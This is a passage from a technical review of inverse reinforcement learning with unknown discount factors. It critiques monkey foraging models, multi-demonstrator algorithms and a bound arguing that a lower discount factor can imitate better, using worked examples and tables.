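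The fitted rewards are doubtful too. The weights for trips starting next to the banana give a reward of −3.9 for moving to a neighbouring corn platform. Zheng infers that the monkeys care only about the banana, but notes that the model has no option to leave, so they have to keep moving even when it isn't worthwhile. The model also allows returns to empty platforms, which the monkeys never made. It often predicts these returns because corn adds only 0.53 to the reward of a move. For trips starting at the banana, predicting that the monkeys visit the four remaining platforms in random order would score −3.18, better than the fitted model's −3.43.

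On balance, the trips suggest that lone monkeys didn't mind reaching the banana a few moves later, but they don't show that the monkeys planned ahead or that γ was close to 0.99. Zheng didn't fit the model with a conventional γ such as 0.9 for comparison, so we can't tell whether estimating γ improved the predictions.

### Monkeys foraging in competition

Zheng used the same approach for trips on which a second monkey joined. Of 299 such trips, 126 were usable. Each usable trip went into the data twice, once from the dominant monkey's perspective and once from the subordinate's. If both monkeys arrive at a platform together, the dominant one gets the food.

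The model treats the other monkey as part of the environment, so Zheng needed the probability of each move that monkey could make. One version of the model uses the frequencies observed in the data. The others assume that each monkey reasons about its competitor. A level-1 monkey expects its competitor to follow a simple fixed pattern of moves, and a level-2 monkey expects its competitor to be a level-1 monkey.

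| Monkey | Model of the competitor | w₁ | w₂ | γ | Average test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Observed frequencies | 10.24 | 0.31 | 0.82 | −7.18 |
| Dominant | Level 1 | 10.24 | 0.34 | 0.86 | −6.88 |
| Dominant | Level 2 | 10.24 | 0.34 | 0.99 | −7.34 |
| Subordinate | Observed frequencies | 10.10 | 0.69 | 0.58 | −7.19 |
| Subordinate | Level 1 | 10.10 | 0.69 | 0.58 | −8.00 |
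| Subordinate | Level 2 | 10.10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −6.39 |

Zheng picked the model with the best test score for each rank and concluded that subordinates (γ = 0.65) are more short-sighted than dominants (γ = 0.86). The dominant monkey has the higher γ under all three assumptions about the competitor. The size of the difference is much less certain, since the dominant's γ ranges from 0.82 to 0.99 across those assumptions.

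Two of the subordinate estimates aren't the best-fitting values for their models. When Zheng plotted the likelihood against γ, it peaked at 0.01 for the models with estimates of about 0.58. Only the level-2 estimate, 0.65, was close to the peak of its curve. When the likelihood isn't concave, the search result can depend on the starting point, and Zheng ran the search for only 30 rounds.

The weights hadn't settled either. Zheng finds it reassuring that w₁ is similar for both ranks, because the value of food shouldn't depend on a monkey's rank. But on the test trips, all six models predicted more food than the monkeys collected, by 0.69 to 0.88 on a scale where the banana counts as 1. At the best-fitting weights, this mismatch should be close to zero. If the mismatch was as large in training, w₁ was still falling when the search stopped. At Zheng's learning rate, w₁ could fall by only about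 half a unit in 30 rounds, so the similar values may just reflect the shared starting range of 10 to 11.

Waiting is also hard to interpret because the records don't include how long each move took. If a monkey was getting the banana out of the container while its competitor made three moves, it appears to have chosen to stay put three times. Zheng removed the penalty for standing still to allow for this, but because corn has a negative reward under the fitted weights, the model then predicts far too much waiting. When the dominant monkey is next to the banana and the subordinate is on the neighbouring corn platform, the best subordinate model predicts that the subordinate will stay 89% of the time. In the data, subordinates on that platform stayed about a third of the time and most often moved to the next corn platform.

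A low γ for subordinates could also reflect the risk of losing food to the dominant. Ideally, the model would represent this risk in the competitor's moves, so that γ measured only impatience. If the model underestimates how often the dominant takes food or chases the subordinate away, fitting it can produce a lower γ to compensate. Zheng removed all threats and retreats from the records before fitting and describes the competition models as prototypes. The lower γ is therefore weak evidence that subordinates are less patient by nature.

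Comparing demonstrators who want the same things but discount differently can reveal more about their shared reward. Giwa and Lee (2021) studied this case in *A Marginal Log-Likelihood Approach for the Estimation of Discount Factors*, and Yao and colleagues later developed algorithms that infer both the shared reward and each demonstrator's γ.

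## Several demonstrators who share a reward but discount differently

Zheng fitted separate food and distance weights for dominant and subordinate monkeys. In the 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues, the demonstrators instead act in one environment and share one reward function, which depends only on the state a demonstrator enters. Each demonstrator k has its own discount factor γₖ. The analyst knows the transition probabilities and every demonstrator's complete policy, but not the discount factors.

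Cao and colleagues showed that two demonstrators can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant if their discount factors are known. When the discount factors are unknown, each extra demonstrator adds behaviour to learn from but also another γ to estimate.

The toy domain, the smallest of the paper's three test problems, has four states. A demonstrator starts in s₀ and chooses one of three actions. If the action fails, the demonstrator stays in s₀ and can try again. From s₁ or s₂, it moves to s₃, where the task ends.

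| Action in s₀ | Leads to | Chance of success | Rewards | Best when γ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | s₃ | 0.95 | 10 | below 0.43 |
| a₁ | s₁, then s₃ | 0.90 | 6, then 10 | between 0.43 and 0.88 |
| a₂ | s₂, then s₃ | 0.60 | 7, then 10 | above 0.88 |

An impatient demonstrator therefore chooses a₀, an intermediate one a₁ and a patient one a₂.

### How two demonstrators end up with the same γ

The obvious extension of Ng and Russell's linear programme adds up the value gaps between demonstrated and next-best actions across all the demonstrators, and also searches over their discount factors. Yao and colleagues found that, in the toy domain, this method gives discount factors of 0, 1 and 1 and puts a reward only on s₃.

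This solution meets the programme's conditions because they allow ties. At γ = 0 only the next step counts, so a₀ is clearly the best way to reach s₃, which explains the impatient demonstrator's choice. At γ = 1 delay does not reduce the value of a reward, and all three actions eventually reach s₃, so they are equally good. The intermediate and patient demonstrators are therefore indifferent between the actions, and the solution would fit any choice they made. In the total, the impatient demonstrator's large gap makes up for the other two demonstrators' zero gaps.

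To prevent this, Yao and colleagues assume that any two demonstrators choose different actions in at least one state, and that each one's action there is strictly better than the other's under its own discounting. Their algorithm, MPLP-IRL, applies the assumption in two steps for each candidate set of discount factors.

A first linear programme searches for a reward that makes the demonstrated actions strictly better than as many alternatives as possible. Multiplying the reward by a positive number scales every gap in value between a demonstrated action and an alternative, so the programme can raise any positive gap to at least 1 and count the gaps that reach 1. If it can't separate two demonstrators in any state, the algorithm rejects the candidate set. Otherwise, a second programme maximises the smallest of the gaps the first one found, minus a penalty on large rewards, so a large gap for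 one demonstrator can no longer make up for a zero gap for another.

### Why maximum likelihood can miss the demonstrators

For softmax demonstrators with known discount factors, maximum likelihood gives the same answer as maximum causal entropy IRL. This likelihood is discounted, so the log-probability of the choice at step t has weight γᵗ. If γ is unknown, the analyst's choice of γ also changes these weights. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so lowering γ can improve the total simply by giving later choices less weight.

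Suppose a demonstrator takes each of two actions half the time at every step, and the fitted policy matches this exactly. Each choice adds log ½ ≈ −0.69, so the discounted log-likelihood is −0.69/(1 − γ). This is −6.9 at γ = 0.9, −1.4 at γ = 0.5 and −0.69 at γ = 0. Maximising it over γ gives γ = 0, whatever the demonstrator's true discount factor.

Yao and colleagues prove more generally that a reward and discount factors can reproduce all the demonstrators without maximising this likelihood. The discounted weights cause this problem, not maximum likelihood itself. If every recorded choice counts equally, as in the economists' models, no policy has a higher expected log-likelihood than the demonstrator's own. Any reward and discount factors that reproduce the demonstrators then maximise the likelihood, although several combinations may tie.

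### Searching on two levels

Yao and colleagues also developed an algorithm for softmax demonstrators, MPMCE-IRL, which avoids maximising the likelihood over the discount factors. Both algorithms use an outer search to propose a set of discount factors and an inner search to fit the shared reward with those factors held fixed.

In MPLP-IRL, the score for a set of factors is the smallest gap minus the penalty on large rewards. In MPMCE-IRL, the inner search fits the reward by ordinary maximum likelihood and compares the discounted feature counts of the fitted policies with those of the demonstrators. If the mismatch, weighted by the fitted reward, is below a threshold, the score is the total discounted entropy of the policies. Otherwise, the score is the negative of the mismatch, which guides the search towards factors that fit better.

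With three demonstrators, trying every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01 would take about a million inner fits, and each further demonstrator would multiply that by about a hundred. Yao and colleagues instead use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the scores found so far and uses it to choose which factors to try next. In the toy domain, MPLP-IRL matched the best score from a full grid search within 100 rounds. MPMCE-IRL took fewer than 50 rounds to reach the score of the true reward and discount factors.

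### How many demonstrators are enough

Whether any reward can explain all the softmax demonstrators at a given set of discount factors is a question of linear algebra, and Yao and colleagues adapt the rank test from Rolland and colleagues to answer it. For each demonstrator k and action a,

Pₐ(r + γₖVₖ) − Vₖ = λ log πₖ(a).

Here r and Vₖ list the reward and the demonstrator's value of each state, Pₐ is the transition matrix of action a, λ is the temperature, and πₖ(a) lists the probability of action a in each state. Once the analyst fixes the discount factors, the equations are linear in the reward and the values. Let Φ be the matrix of coefficients and b the column of terms on the right. A reward that reproduces every demonstrator exists exactly when

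rank [Φ, b] = rank Φ.

With K demonstrators and n states, this reward is unique up to a constant if the rank is also (K + 1)n − 1. If the discount factors are wrong, there may be no such reward, or a unique one that differs from the true reward.

With m actions, each extra demonstrator adds mn equations but only n unknown values. The last two columns show these counts for the toy domain, which has four states and three actions.

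| Demonstrators | Equations | Unknowns | Toy domain: equations and unknowns | Toy domain: distinct equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2mn | 3n | 24 and 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 3mn | 4n | 36 and 16 | 18 |

In the toy domain, the choice of action matters only in s₀, so each equation for any other state appears three times. Two demonstrators therefore give only as many distinct equations as there are unknowns.

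Yao and colleagues tried every pair of discount factors, in steps of 0.01, for two demonstrators in the toy domain. Whenever the two values differed, one reward, unique up to a constant, reproduced both policies exactly. They then tested these rewards in randomly changed environments and measured the generalisation error, the share of the best achievable value that an agent loses by planning with the inferred reward. About 40% of the rewards had an error above 0.5.

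All the rewards in this test explained the demonstrations perfectly, so the test clearly shows the difference between fit and accuracy. It also shows that the harm in Skalse and Abate's worst-case theorems can be common. However, the 40% figure weights every pair on the grid equally, including many that no analyst would consider plausible.

In all three domains, only the true discount factors passed the rank test on the grid when there were three demonstrators. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that enough demonstrators can identify both the reward and the discount factors. But the grid included the true factors, and a search in steps of 0.01 can miss other exact solutions between grid points.

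A calculation for the toy domain suggests that it did. Each demonstrator's policy in s₀ has two independent probabilities, so three demonstrators give six. There are seven unknowns (three discount factors and four rewards), which normally leaves a curve of solutions. Both columns below give the same three policies, apart from rounding. This assumes that the temperature is 1, that staying in s₀ has a true reward of 0, and that the task ends at s₃.

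| | True value | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| γ, impatient demonstrator | 0.30 | 0.166 |
| γ, intermediate demonstrator | 0.50 | 0.386 |
| γ, patient demonstrator | 0.95 | 0.882 |
| Reward in s₀ | 0 | 16.81 |
| Reward in s₁ | 6 | 5.72 |
| Reward in s₂ | 7 | −1.96 |
| Reward in s₃ | 10 | 8.98 |

The alternative keeps the order of the discount factors but gets two of the rewards badly wrong. Suppose a₂ now succeeds only 10% of the time, and an agent with γ = 0.95 plans with the alternative rewards. It chooses a₂ because failing keeps it in s₀, where it expects to collect 16.81 again. Its true expected return is 11.4, but choosing a₁ would have given it 15.4.

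In richer environments, two demonstrators may be enough. If the actions affect enough states to meet the rank condition of n − 1 given earlier, each policy determines both Vₖ and the sum uₖ = r + γₖVₖ, up to the same constant. The shared reward must then satisfy

r = u₁ − γ₁V₁ = u₂ − γ₂V₂

up to a constant. This gives n − 1 equations for two unknown discount factors, and they have only one solution unless some weighted sum of V₁ and V₂ is the same in every state. A large grid where the demonstrators face many different choices may therefore reveal more than adding demonstrators to a problem with only one real choice.

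### What the algorithms recovered

The other two test problems are grid worlds. In the big-small domain, the reward is 2 for reaching a nearby cell, 20 for reaching a distant one and −2 for any other step. In the cliff domain, the reward is 20 for reaching the goal and −10 for falling, with a small negative reward for each step, and one move in ten goes in a random wrong direction. Yao and colleagues used three demonstrators in each domain and gave the algorithms each demonstrator's exact policy.

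They tested the learned rewards in 100 randomly changed versions of each domain, with randomly chosen discount factors. The table gives the mean generalisation error and its standard deviation.

| Method | Toy | Big-small | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious extension of the linear programme | 0.213 ± 0.218 | not reported | not reported |
| MPLP-IRL | 0.009 ± 0.040 | 0.039 ± 0.117 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MPMCE-IRL | 0.21 ± 0.25 | 0.040 ± 0.065 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

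MPLP-IRL clearly improves on the obvious extension in the toy domain. MPMCE-IRL loses about a fifth of the achievable value there, which Yao and colleagues attribute to an error in the reward for s₀. That reward also had the largest error in the alternative solution above, so the demonstrations may not have determined it.

The low errors in the grid worlds are harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues divide each loss by the best achievable value, which can be negative when steps are penalized. In the big-small domain, for example, an agent with γ = 0.3 that starts three steps from the small reward, and further from the large one, can achieve a value of at most −2.4. Any loss from that start would count as a negative error and lower the average. They don't report how often this happened.

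The learned discount factors are much less accurate than the rewards. For the linear-programming demonstrators, who always take the best action, a range of discount factors gives the same policy.

| Domain | True range | MPLP-IRL | True γ, softmax demonstrators | MPMCE-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0 to 0.43 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| Toy | 0.43 to 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Toy | 0.87 to 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
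| Big-small | 0 to 0.2 | 0.38 | 0 or 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Big-small | 0.2 to 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Big-small | 0.87 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Cliff | 0.06 to 0.28 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff | 0.28 to 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Cliff | 0.52 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The paper gives two values for the most impatient softmax demonstrator in the big-small domain, 0.1 in the description and 0 in the results.

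Both algorithms put the demonstrators in the right order every time, but four of the nine discount factors estimated by MPLP-IRL fall outside the true range. In the toy domain, the estimate for the intermediate demonstrator is 0.35. With that discount factor and the true reward, the demonstrator would choose a₀, but it actually chose a₁. The learned reward compensates for this error. An analyst could use these results to tell which demonstrators are more patient, but not how patient each one is.

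Eight of the nine estimates from MPMCE-IRL are too high and none is too low. Once the mismatch is below the threshold, the algorithm gives higher scores to solutions with higher discounted entropy, which increases with γ. It can therefore increase the score by raising the discount factors until the mismatch becomes too large, which likely explains the overestimates.

Yao and colleagues didn't compare their algorithms with fixing plausible but different discount factors for the three demonstrators. Their results with two demonstrators show that badly chosen factors can lead to poor rewards, but they don't show how much estimating the factors would improve on a sensible guess.

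### Estimated policies and different wants

The algorithms would face a harder problem with recorded behaviour, because the analyst would have only estimates of the policies. When there are more independent equations than unknowns, even small sampling errors will usually leave the equations with no exact solution for any set of discount factors, including the true one, so the analyst has to accept an approximate match. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch threshold in MPMCE-IRL allows more solutions than the exact theory does. Even with exact policies, the discount factors it inferred were off by as much as 0.32, so estimates from a modest number of demonstrations could be considerably worse.

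The inference also depends on the demonstrators sharing a reward. If each could have a different reward, the analyst would again have to infer each γ from one demonstrator's behaviour, and when the reward depends only on the state, that behaviour fits any γ. Yao and colleagues give the example of a health app whose users choose between goals for less than one year, one to two years, or more than two years. These choices may reflect how far ahead the users plan, but someone who wants to lose weight before an operation may also have a different reward from someone trying to stay fit.

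In the delay example, such a difference can look like a difference in patience. Suppose two demonstrators both discount at 0.5 and value the small reward S at 1, but one values the large reward L at 4 and the other at 6. At delay 1, their log-odds of waiting are 1 and 2. An analyst who assumes that both value L at 4 would infer discount factors of 0.5 and 0.75 and wrongly conclude that the second demonstrator is more patient.

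Choices at a second delay would reveal the mistake. The analyst's model gives the second demonstrator log-odds of 1.25 at delay 2, but the true value is 0.5. Data from several delays or states can show that a shared reward doesn't fit, if the model has few enough unknowns. In the toy domain, however, two demonstrators fit exactly at every pair of different discount factors, so the same check would be unlikely to reveal a mistake.

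A weaker assumption may be enough if the aim is to learn good behaviour. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study teachers whose rewards are random variations on one underlying reward. They show that IRL algorithms that match the teachers' feature counts learn approximately optimal policies for the underlying reward. This guarantee covers only the learned policy, so an analyst may still be unable to separate small differences in reward from differences in discounting.

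### Other work on several demonstrators

Giwa and Lee presented their method at a robotics conference in 2021, three years before the paper by Yao and colleagues. The method estimates the discount factors of several experts using a marginal log-likelihood. In general, a marginal likelihood averages over an unknown quantity instead of choosing one value for it. Yao and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first study of demonstrators who share a reward but have different planning horizons. They don't cite Giwa and Lee's method or compare their algorithms with it.

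Zheng suggests estimating the weights and discount factors of both competing monkeys together by treating them as players in a game. This would make better use of trips on which each monkey responds to the other. But each monkey would still have its own weights, so the analyst would also have to assume that one monkey's weights on food and distance match the other's.

Other researchers keep the shared reward but let demonstrators differ in skill. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) add demonstrations from less capable experts to those of an optimal one. They prove that the extra demonstrations can greatly reduce the set of rewards compatible with the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers demonstrators who are all imperfect. In its maximum entropy baseline, the analyst sets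 a softmax temperature for each demonstrator, which can depend on how suboptimal that demonstrator is, and then fits only the shared reward. All the demonstrators have the same γ.

Changing the temperature can't always reproduce the effect of changing γ. At the jackpot fork, a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 goes right more often than left at any temperature. If an analyst assumed γ = 0.9 for everyone, lack of skill could not explain a demonstrator who usually went left.

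## Why a discount factor below the true one can imitate better

An analyst who has few demonstrations and only wants to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour may do better with a discount factor γ below the true one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu argue for this in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a proof and simulations. The simulations give the claim some support, but the proof has serious gaps.

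A small example shows how a low γ could help. At a fork, the left branch gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while the right branch leads to a room where the demonstrator could stay forever without reward. A demonstrator with γ = 0.99 would go left. The analyst has no demonstrations from this fork and wrongly infers a reward of 0.1 for every step in the room. An agent that plans with this inferred reward and γ = 0.99 values the room at 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so it goes right. With γ = 0.5, it values the room at only 0.2 and goes left, as the demonstrator would.

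A low γ makes imitation worse where patience matters. At the jackpot fork, for example, an agent with γ below 0.47 takes the smaller reward. Whether a low γ helps overall depends on how large the errors in the inferred reward are, and so partly on how much data the analyst has.

### A bound with two terms

Xu and colleagues consider a demonstrator that always takes the best action by its own discount factor, γ₀, and whose rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. The analyst observes N pairs of states and actions, infers a reward using a discount factor γ no higher than γ₀, and works out the best policy for that reward and that γ. The theorem limits how much this policy can lose compared with the demonstrator's, by the true reward and γ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from any starting state is at most

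[2Rmax/(1 − γ)²] × √[ln(|S||Π|/2δ)/(2N)] + Rmax(γ₀ − γ)/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)].

Here |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The reward term, before the plus sign, allows for errors in the reward due to scarce data, so it shrinks as N grows. It also increases with γ. The planning term, after the plus sign, allows for the loss from planning with too little patience, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. Since the two terms move in opposite directions as γ changes, Xu and colleagues conclude that an intermediate γ should imitate best.

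Suppose the maximum reward is 1, γ₀ is 0.99, the environment has 100 states and 5 actions, and the analyst has 100 samples and wants 95% confidence. If all 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies count as possible, the reward term at γ = 0.9 is 183 and the planning term is 90, so the bound on the loss is 273. This bound is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100, which is the return from receiving 1 at every step (1/(1 − 0.99)). Even if only one policy counted as possible, the bound would be 127, which is still above 100.

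The table gives the bound for other values of γ and larger samples.

| γ | 100 samples | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 105.3 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| 0.9 | 273.2 | 108.3 | 91.8 |
| 0.95 | 812.9 | 153.3 | 87.3 |
| 0.99 | 18,322 | 1,832 | 183.2 |

With 100 samples, the bound is lowest at γ = 0. Its minimum moves to an intermediate value of γ only above about 1,340 samples.

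The formula is easier to understand in terms of the effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ). In this example, the planning term is 100 − H and the whole bound is cH² + 100 − H, where c is proportional to 1/√N. The bound is lowest at H = 1/(2c), so the best horizon grows with the square root of the sample size. Its value at that point is 100 − H/2. The true γ of 0.99 corresponds to H = 100, so the theorem can't guarantee a loss below 50 when the best γ is below the true one. The bound only falls to 50 at about 13 million samples, when the best γ reaches 0.99. At most, then, the theorem shows that the loss should fall and then rise as γ increases, and it gives almost no information about the size of the loss.

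### Does a higher γ allow more policies?

According to Xu and colleagues, the reward term grows with γ partly because more policies can be optimal at a higher γ. They compare this to curve fitting, where a more flexible curve follows the noise in a small sample too closely. They claim that only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, and that the set of possible optimal policies expands steadily as γ rises.

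But the claim doesn't follow from their definition of this set. The set contains every policy that is optimal for at least one reward function in which each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. For any deterministic policy, a reward function that gives 1 to each action the policy chooses and 0 to every other action meets this condition. An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, and any other action would give it 0, so the policy is optimal whatever γ is. The set therefore contains every deterministic policy at every γ, including γ = 0. The example has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ such policies.

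The proof in the paper's appendix has three errors. One is in the case γ = 0, where the proof correctly states that a particular reward function has only one optimal policy, but the definition counts the optimal policies of all the allowed reward functions together.

To show that the set grows, the proof takes a policy that is optimal at γ and changes the reward so that the same policy is optimal at a higher discount factor γ′. It does this by subtracting (1 − γ/γ′)V(s) from the reward of every action in state s, where V(s) is the state's original value. The same change lets an analyst explain one demonstrator with any γ when the reward depends only on the state. It also works when γ′ is lower than γ, as long as both are above zero, so the argument actually shows that the sets are equal.

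For γ close to 1, Xu and colleagues choose a convenient transition function in their proof, although the theorem is supposed to hold for a given one. With that choice, at least |S|(|A| − 1)^(|S| − 1) policies can be optimal, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. They describe this as nearly all policies, but with 100 states and 5 actions it is about one in 200 million policies.

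The claim holds in a different problem, where the agent knows the reward and has to estimate the transition probabilities. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) fixed the reward and counted the policies that are optimal for at least one transition function. If no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward, there is only one such policy at γ = 0. The set of these policies never shrinks as γ rises. If the highest reward isn't available in every state, the set contains at least |A|^(|S| − 2) policies for a high enough γ, which with 5 actions is at least 4% of all policies.

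Their proof works by slowing the environment down. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5. If the environment stays in its current state with probability 8/9 at each step and otherwise behaves as before, an agent with γ = 0.9 ranks all policies exactly as the less patient agent did in the faster environment. Any policy that is optimal at the lower γ can therefore be optimal at the higher one in a suitable environment.

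Jiang and colleagues warn that if the rewards could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every γ. The claim would hold if the reward were fixed, but then IRL would have no reward to infer.

Milder restrictions don't clearly help. Making the reward depend only on the state isn't enough, because the change of reward in the appendix still works. Allowing only a few candidate rewards can make the set of optimal choices depend on γ, but the set need not grow. In the second fork from Samiei and colleagues, where the known rewards are 10 on the left and 0, 50 and −50 on the right, the only optimal choice is right at γ = 0.5 and left at γ = 0.9, so neither set contains the other.

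Capping the size of rewards might help if the analyst also required a minimum gap in value between the demonstrated action and the alternatives. A higher γ lets capped rewards add up over more steps, which can produce larger gaps. Xu and colleagues use both restrictions in their linear programme, but they don't prove that the set of policies grows under these restrictions.

### What is left of the proof

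Even if the number of possible policies stays the same, the printed bound is still lowest at an intermediate γ for large enough samples, because the reward term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice. One factor appears because an error in the reward adds up over the planning horizon. The other limits how much worse an action can be than the demonstrator's.

The theorem that introduces this limit correctly uses the true discount factor γ₀, because the limit concerns the demonstrator's own values. Later in the derivation, Xu and colleagues replace γ₀ with γ. If we restore γ₀ and keep the number of policies constant, the bound becomes a straight line in H, so it is lowest at one end of the range, never in between. In the example, it is lowest at γ = 0 below about 3.4 million samples and at γ = 0.99 above that.

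The theorem also divides by √N, where N is the sample size, but the derivation in the appendix multiplies by it. In the example, multiplying instead of dividing would raise the reward term at γ = 0.9 from 183 to about 18,300. Xu and colleagues argue that larger errors become less likely as N grows, but for a fixed level of confidence the formula they derive still gives a weaker guarantee with more data. Dividing by √N would make sense if each observation had a small effect on an average, but here a single observation can settle the analyst's estimate of what the demonstrator does in a state, however many other observations there are.

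The proof also shows only that some reward compatible with the estimated behaviour is close to the true one. An algorithm may choose a different reward from the compatible set, however much data it has. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the chosen reward's error may differ from their bound.

A simpler bound still holds and is useful. If the inferred reward is wrong by at most ε for every state and action, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) plus the planning term. This bound doesn't require counting policies, and it explains why a low γ limited the damage in the room example. But it isn't a general argument for a low γ, because with a maximum reward of 1 and the same ε at every γ, the bound falls as γ rises to its true value, unless ε is at least one half. For smaller errors, a lower γ lowers the bound only if the errors grow enough with γ, so the case for a lower γ has to rest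 mainly on experiments.

### Four grid tasks

Xu and colleagues tested their claim on four kinds of grid and generated ten random environments of each. Every demonstrator had a γ of 0.99 and nine possible actions in each state, and there was a 10% chance of a random move.

| Task | Size of grid | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
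| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at each of 10 objects, depending on outer colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1 near objects of both colours, −1 near the second colour only, 0 elsewhere |

They chose the discount factor γ by cross-validation. They put 80% of the demonstrated choices in a training set and the other 20% in a validation set, then drew 20 candidates for γ at random between 0 and 0.99. For each candidate, they fitted a reward to the training set, computed the best policy for that reward and candidate, and counted the policy's wrong actions on the validation set. They kept the candidate with the fewest errors. To judge the result, they counted the states in the whole environment where the policy's action differed from the demonstrator's.

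With a modified version of Ng and Russell's linear programme, the chosen γ led to fewer wrong actions than the true γ of 0.99 in all four tasks. With limited data, the number of errors usually fell at first as γ increased from zero, then rose sharply. Cross-validation did almost as well as an idealised procedure that trained on all the demonstrations and chose γ by checking every state. This is encouraging because the validation sets were small. An analyst with 100 demonstrated choices would have only 20 for validation.

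Every candidate γ was below the true value of 0.99, so the procedure could only choose one that was too low. The evidence that a lower γ can imitate better is that the chosen values did better than 0.99 itself. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether 0.995 would have done better or worse than 0.99. An analyst of real behaviour wouldn't know the true γ and so couldn't use it as the upper limit of the search.

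The best γ also changed with the amount of data. It was high with the smallest samples, fell sharply as data increased, then slowly rose again. The theorem doesn't predict the fall, because in its bound more data can only favour a higher γ. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very little data, a high γ helps the analyst generalise from what the demonstrator did in one state to nearby states. This may well be right, but the theorem doesn't include that benefit.

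The linear programme may account for some of the result. To compute the value of the demonstrator's policy, the analyst needs to know what the demonstrator does in every state. Xu and colleagues set the transition probabilities to zero in states without demonstrations, so each of these states is worth only its own reward. This leaves out future rewards worth up to γ/(1 − γ) times the maximum reward, a factor of 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The agent, however, uses the real transitions when it later plans with the inferred reward. A low γ may therefore do better because it reduces the effect of a wrong model of the environment, a problem close to the one Jiang and colleagues studied.

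Xu and colleagues also removed Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards, to isolate the effect of γ. That penalty also limits overfitting, so a low γ may be partly making up for its absence. These experiments therefore don't show how much a low γ would help an analyst who kept the penalty.

Xu and colleagues report similar results for maximum entropy IRL. That method doesn't discount, so they varied the number of steps in the planning horizon instead, up to a true value of 20. For each horizon, they generated new demonstrations of that length while keeping the total number of demonstrated states constant. With 100 states' worth of data, a horizon of 20 gives 5 demonstrations and a horizon of 5 gives 20, each from a random starting point. Some of the advantage of a shorter horizon could therefore come from the more varied starting points. They matched demonstration length to the horizon to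 avoid under-representing the ends of long demonstrations, but an analyst with a fixed set of recordings couldn't do the same.

The linear-programming experiments are reasonable evidence that a γ below the true one can improve imitation when data is limited and the analyst uses this method. They don't test the theorem's prediction about the size of the loss, because the error count treats every wrong action alike. A different but equally good action counts as an error, and a mistake that loses a lot of value in one state counts only once.

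### Why a better-fitting γ is not evidence of impatience

Cross-validation selected values of γ below 0.99 even though every simulated demonstrator had a γ of 0.99. The best γ also changed as Xu and colleagues added data, while the demonstrator's patience stayed the same. Here γ works more like the strength of a penalty, which an analyst adjusts to the amount of data, than a measure of patience. An analyst who ran this procedure on a real person and got a γ of 0.6 therefore couldn't conclude from it that the person was short-sighted.

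In the gridworlds, all goals give the same reward, and the demonstrator heads for the nearest one. Demonstrators with discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99 would both behave this way, apart from small effects of the random moves. Given the same demonstrations and candidates, cross-validation would choose the same γ for both, so we can't infer from the chosen value which demonstrator was more patient.

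*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) describes a more general form of this problem. It uses the known result that, in a finite environment with a fixed reward, the optimal policy stops changing once γ exceeds a threshold, which the paper calls the Blackwell discount factor. If two optimal demonstrators both have discount factors above this threshold, an analyst watching them in that environment couldn't tell their discount factors apart, even knowing the reward.

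A low γ can also imitate well with the wrong reward. Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0.99 walks down a corridor to a goal with a reward of 1. An analyst who assumes γ = 0 can reproduce this walk by giving each cell a reward of 0.99 to the power of its distance from the goal. The agent then steps toward the goal from every cell, just as the demonstrator does. But the analyst has inferred a reward of 0.90 for a cell ten steps from the goal, where the true reward is zero, and the agent would still walk to the goal's old location if someone removed the goal.

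In this example, the analyst has turned the demonstrator's long-term values into immediate rewards. The result is close to behavioural cloning, which copies the action taken in each state without inferring any preferences. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that with plenty of data, their linear programme made few errors even at a very low γ. They explain that with that much data, the programme can match the demonstrator's behaviour step by step and gains little from reasoning about the future. This is a bad sign for an analyst who wants to know the demonstrator's preferences.

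Xu and colleagues propose learning the reward and γ together as a more natural form of IRL. This is sensible for imitation, but the pair that makes the fewest errors may have the wrong γ, the wrong reward, or both. Cross-validation selects the pair by imitation error alone, whereas estimating γ by likelihood is at least an attempt to recover the true value. With either method, a transfer test is a better check on the reward than a lower error count.

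### Regularising γ or the reward

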